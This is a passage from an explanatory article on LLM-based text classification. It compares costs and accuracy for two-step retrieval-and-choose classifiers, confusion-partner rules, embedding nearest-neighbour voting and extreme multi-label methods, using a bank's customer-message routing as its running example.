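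Definitions written without examples can also be wrong. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped significantly when the definitions in a prompt were swapped or corrupted, so the models were relying on them. If the bank uses a label in an unusual way, a strong model given only the label names will probably write the usual definition, and the small model will classify by that definition. Someone who knows the bank's conventions should read the 77 definitions before they are used, which takes far less time than labelling thousands of messages.

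### What the saving is worth

Writing the label knowledge for BANKING77 cost $3.40. After that, classifying a thousand messages cost about $0.06 with SLKR and $4.11 with GPT-5.6 Sol. For n thousand messages, the totals in dollars are

SLKR: 3.40 + 0.06 n,

GPT-5.6 Sol: 4.11 n.

SLKR is cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol after about 840 messages. For a million messages, SLKR costs about $63 and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4,111. Wu and colleagues give SLKR's total cost as $0.43 per thousand classifications, which spreads the fixed $3.40 over 9,240 classifications. Those are three runs over the same 3,080 messages, and a single run would cost $1.16 per thousand.

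The strong model is also more accurate, getting about 86 more messages right per thousand than SLKR. It costs about $4.05 more per thousand messages, or 4.7 cents per additional correct answer. A clerk paid $20 an hour earns that in less than nine seconds, so if redirecting a misrouted message takes a clerk a minute, the strong model costs less overall. SLKR makes more sense when errors cost little, as in sorting a large archive, or when the messages can't leave the bank's own computers. In the second case, the strong model still needs to process the label names, but not the customers' messages.

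### Rules learned from labelled mistakes

SLKR's strong model has to guess which labels the small model will confuse. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, measure it. They run a two-step classifier on labelled training texts and count how often it answers l' when the right label is l. Call that count c(l → l'). The confusion partner of l is the label l' for which

c(l → l') + c(l' → l)

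is highest. Suppose the bank's classifier files 30 reverted top-ups under top_up_failed and 12 failed ones under top_up_reverted. The pair's total is 42, and if no other label has a higher total with either, the two become each other's partners. From then on, whenever one appears among the ten retrieved candidates, the system adds the other.

A language model also writes rules for the most frequently confused pairs. For each mistake, it states what in the text pointed to the right label. It then condenses these observations into one rule for each direction of the confusion, and merges the two where both exist. The table gives macro-F1 in percent with Qwen3-32B as the classifier:

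| What the classifier reads | Contract clauses (100 labels) | Research areas (134) | Shop products (351) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 57.1 | 56.6 | 65.5 |
| 10 retrieved labels | 54.3 | 53.4 | 66.7 |
| 10 labels and their partners | 58.3 | 53.6 | 74.2 |
| 10 labels and rules | 55.9 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| 10 labels, partners and rules | 58.9 | 57.7 | 76.7 |

Retrieval alone made results worse on the two datasets with 100 and 134 labels, and helped only slightly with 351. But on BANKING77, SLKR's shortlist raised accuracy by about four points. SLKR kept 15 labels instead of ten, and the model that chose among them was an eighth of the size. A larger model is probably better at choosing from a long list, so it gains less from a short one, and it still can't choose the right label when retrieval has dropped it.

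On shop products, making the shortlist more complete also made the final decision harder. The ten retrieved labels did not include the right one for 14% of products. Adding partners cut this to 1.9%, but the classifier then had more similar labels to choose from, and its error rate when the right label was present rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. Adding rules lowered that error rate to 17.1%. Multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives about 73% of products classified correctly with retrieval alone, 77% with partners and 81% with both partners and rules.

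Gupta and colleagues also presented the same knowledge in two ways, either combining all the rules about a label into one description or stating each rule as a comparison between two named labels. On shop products, the descriptions raised macro-F1 from 74.2 to 74.8, and the comparisons raised it to 76.7. This is some of the more direct evidence that a classifier benefits from reading alternatives together, because the candidate labels stayed the same and the rules came from the same mistakes.

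The method has drawbacks that SLKR avoids. On shop products, the average prompt grew from about 1,300 to 7,100 tokens, and the median time per product rose from 429 to 879 milliseconds. The rules can also be wrong. The three researchers reviewed 50 of them and accepted 87.3% on average.

The larger drawback is the need for labelled data, since a developer who has it could train a classifier instead. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the full training sets, scored 78.1 on contract clauses, 80.4 on research areas and 81.7 on shop products, and the first two scores are about 20 points above the method with partners and rules. With only about three examples per shop category, RoBERTa fell to 31.8, while the rule-based method still scored 70.2. Retrieval without any labelled data already scored 66.7, so most of that 70.2 doesn't come from the examples.

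Labelled messages can also make the generative model unnecessary. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, classified each text by a vote among the labelled training texts with the most similar embeddings. The best embedding model averaged 90.8% accuracy on eight classification tasks. The best generative model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given only the label names and task descriptions and averaged 85.2%. The gap was wider on tasks with many similar labels, including BANKING77. El Assadi and colleagues note that some of the gap may come from embedding models having trained on related data. Comparing messages with each other also avoids relying on short label names. A new message about a vanished top-up resembles a labelled message about the same problem far more than it resembles the words "top up reverted".

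### Thousands of labels

Two-step systems originally became common because some label lists don't fit into a prompt. D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification*, matched job advertisements to skills from a list of about 13,900, and medical papers to drug reactions from a list of about 24,300. Their system adds a step before retrieval, in which a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, reads the text and predicts which terms apply without access to the list. An embedding model then matches those terms to the official labels, and GPT-4 ranks the best matches.

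For the bank, the first model might write "top-up reversed" or "missing money". These phrases look more like the label names than the customer's sentence does, so they are easier to match.

They measured rank-precision at 10. For a text with R correct labels, this is the number of correct ones among the top ten, divided by R or by 10, whichever is smaller. The scores are percentages:

| Method | Skills in job advertisements (HOUSE collection) | Drug reactions in medical papers |
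|---|---|---|
| Most frequent labels, whatever the text | 3.0 | 21.5 |
| Embedding similarity between text and label | 36.8 | 11.7 |
| Model writes terms, embeddings match them | 52.6 | 24.8 |
| The same, then GPT-4 ranks the matches | 65.8 | 27.7 |
| Best fine-tuned system | 61.0 | 46.8 |

Having a model write terms before retrieval added 16 points on the skills task, more than ranking with GPT-4 did. Tuning the prompts used ten unlabelled texts and about 50 labelled ones per task, while the fine-tuned system for skills was trained on about 555,000 examples.

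On the medical papers, embedding similarity did worse than predicting the same common reactions for every paper. Half of these papers are longer than about 20,000 characters, too long for a single vector to represent well. To account for label frequency, the system multiplies each label's similarity s_i by log10(A p_i + 10), where p_i is the label's share in the data. For the medical papers, A was 1,000, so a label with a share of 0.09 has its similarity doubled, and a label that never occurs keeps its original score. For skills, A was 0, which leaves the scores unchanged.

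The model that makes the final choice can't recover a label that the shortlist has dropped. *EURLEX57K*, the collection of EU laws on which Chen, Lin and Lin's dual encoders failed, is an extreme case. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) used a version with 100 labels and an embedding model that kept 32 of them for each law. The shortlists contained 31.2% of the correct labels. Even a model that made no mistakes when choosing from these shortlists would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.312, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.312 / 1.312, or about 0.48. Drawing 32 of the 100 labels at random would keep 32% of the correct ones on average, so the embedding model did no better than chance.

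The second step can fail as well. El Assadi and colleagues had generative models reorder the results of embedding searches. On BRIGHT, whose queries take reasoning to answer, this raised a strong embedding search's nDCG@10 from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, whose searches are more ordinary, the strong embedding model scored 63.1 alone, while the best result with reordering was 60.3. A bank can check both steps on a few hundred labelled messages by counting how often the shortlist contains the right intent and how often the generative model's choice is better than the top-ranked one.
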